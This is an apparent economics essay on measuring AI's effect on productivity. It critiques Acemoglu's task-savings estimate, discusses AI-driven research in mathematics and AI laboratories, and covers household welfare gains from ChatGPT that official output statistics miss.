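The main objection to the formula is that it counts only savings on work that people already do, and better inputs would not fix that. Arnon says his version omits changes in product quality, new products and kinds of work, and effects on innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu sets aside the effects that matter most.

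The same method, applied to the internet in 1995, would have counted savings on postage, printed catalogues and telephone calls. It would have missed search engines and online marketplaces, which were not cheaper versions of anything an office already did, and the reorganisation of shops and warehouses that may have driven part of the growth after 2000.

Adding up savings on existing tasks also omits new firms. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, argues that this method is misleading and compares AI with international trade. When a country opens to trade, much of the gain comes from efficient firms growing while weak ones shrink or close, a kind of gain the method leaves out. If AI is behind some of the rise in new firms since ChatGPT's release, it could raise productivity in a similar way, provided that the newcomers survive and outperform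 the firms they replace.

Some of the omitted effects could lower the estimate. Arnon notes that AI could reduce the quality of products and could slow innovation as well as speed it up. AI also creates work with little value of its own, such as checking whether homework was written by AI. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what AI will save on today's work, not as a ceiling on its total effect.

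### AI that does research

Faster research could be the most important omission, because it would make productivity grow faster instead of raising it once. A one-off saving makes the economy permanently 0.7% larger. If AI-assisted research added just 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth every year, the gain would overtake that saving in about seven years and reach about 3% after thirty.

This is also the strongest reason to expect AI to differ from the internet. The internet helped researchers find papers, share data and work with distant colleagues, but people still had to do the research. AI systems now do some of it themselves. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had solved fewer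 than that from 1992 to 2025.

However, a new theorem adds nothing to national output by itself, and some of the best have little immediate use. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, first produced by an internal Anthropic model, about the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It overturned a basic and long-held assumption of the field, that the number of steps must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method requires, so it will not make software noticeably faster.

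Research inside AI laboratories has a more direct link to productivity, because better models are products that other firms use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

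That unevenness limits how much the whole process can speed up. If AI did six weeks of a ten-week project instantly but could not help with the other four, the project would be only two and a half times as fast. In medicine or engineering, the remaining work includes trials on patients and tests of physical products, which take much longer than checking a proof or running a program.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but a laboratory's total factor productivity rises only if the gain in research is larger than the added cost.

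So far there is much stronger evidence that AI can do research than that its research has raised productivity outside the laboratories. AI research could raise productivity there within a few years, which none of the forecasts based on Acemoglu's formula would have predicted.

### Gains that output statistics miss

Some benefits of AI will never appear in productivity figures, because national output counts mainly what people buy and sell. If a woman who sells homemade jam pays an accountant $200 to work out her sales tax, measured output rises by $200. If a free chatbot gives her the same answer, she saves $200 but measured output doesn't rise. The internet had the same effect when free maps and encyclopaedias replaced printed ones.

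Blank and colleagues' study of American household browsing is one of the few attempts to measure this, and it found large gains in the efficiency of useful online tasks. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways. For example, a woman who has lost her job might use it for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. The economists therefore scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites whose tasks a chatbot could do. They used that score to predict which households would adopt ChatGPT, and compared the households' browsing in 2022 and 2024.

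Adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by 1.51 on a logarithmic scale, or about 4.5 times, and left time on useful tasks almost unchanged. To turn this into a gain in efficiency, the economists needed to know how households normally divide extra time online. They used rainy periods, when people stay in and browse more, and found that useful browsing grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. The calculation is then:

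expected rise in useful browsing = 0.68 × 1.51 = 1.02
unexplained gap = 1.02 − 0.01 = 1.01
implied gain in efficiency = e^1.01 − 1 = about 175%

The model attributes the whole gap to households finishing useful tasks faster. Other assumptions give lower figures, down to 76%.

The starting estimate is very uncertain. Its margin of error implies that leisure browsing could have risen by as little as 11% or to as much as eighteen times its previous level. At the low end, the same calculation gives an efficiency gain of only about 6%. The data also cover home computers but not phones, so time that moved between the two would distort the result. It is reasonable to conclude that households gained something that official statistics do not record, but the study does not provide a reliable estimate of how much.

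The data show more clearly who could have gained. By the end of 2024, 20% of high-income households had used ChatGPT, compared with 13% of low-income ones, as had 24% of younger households and 11% of older ones. Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide. The gap between high-income and low-income households did grow over the previous year, from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, but use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, so the ratio of high-income to low-income adoption fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The gap between younger and older households also grew in percentage points, while the ratio held steady.

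The statistics can also overstate the gains from AI. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company. Those who used AI filled the time they saved with more work, took fewer breaks and mostly ended up working longer. If their employers do not record the extra time, output per hour looks higher than it is. The statistics also leave out the loss of volunteers' answers on Stack Overflow, which never counted as output.
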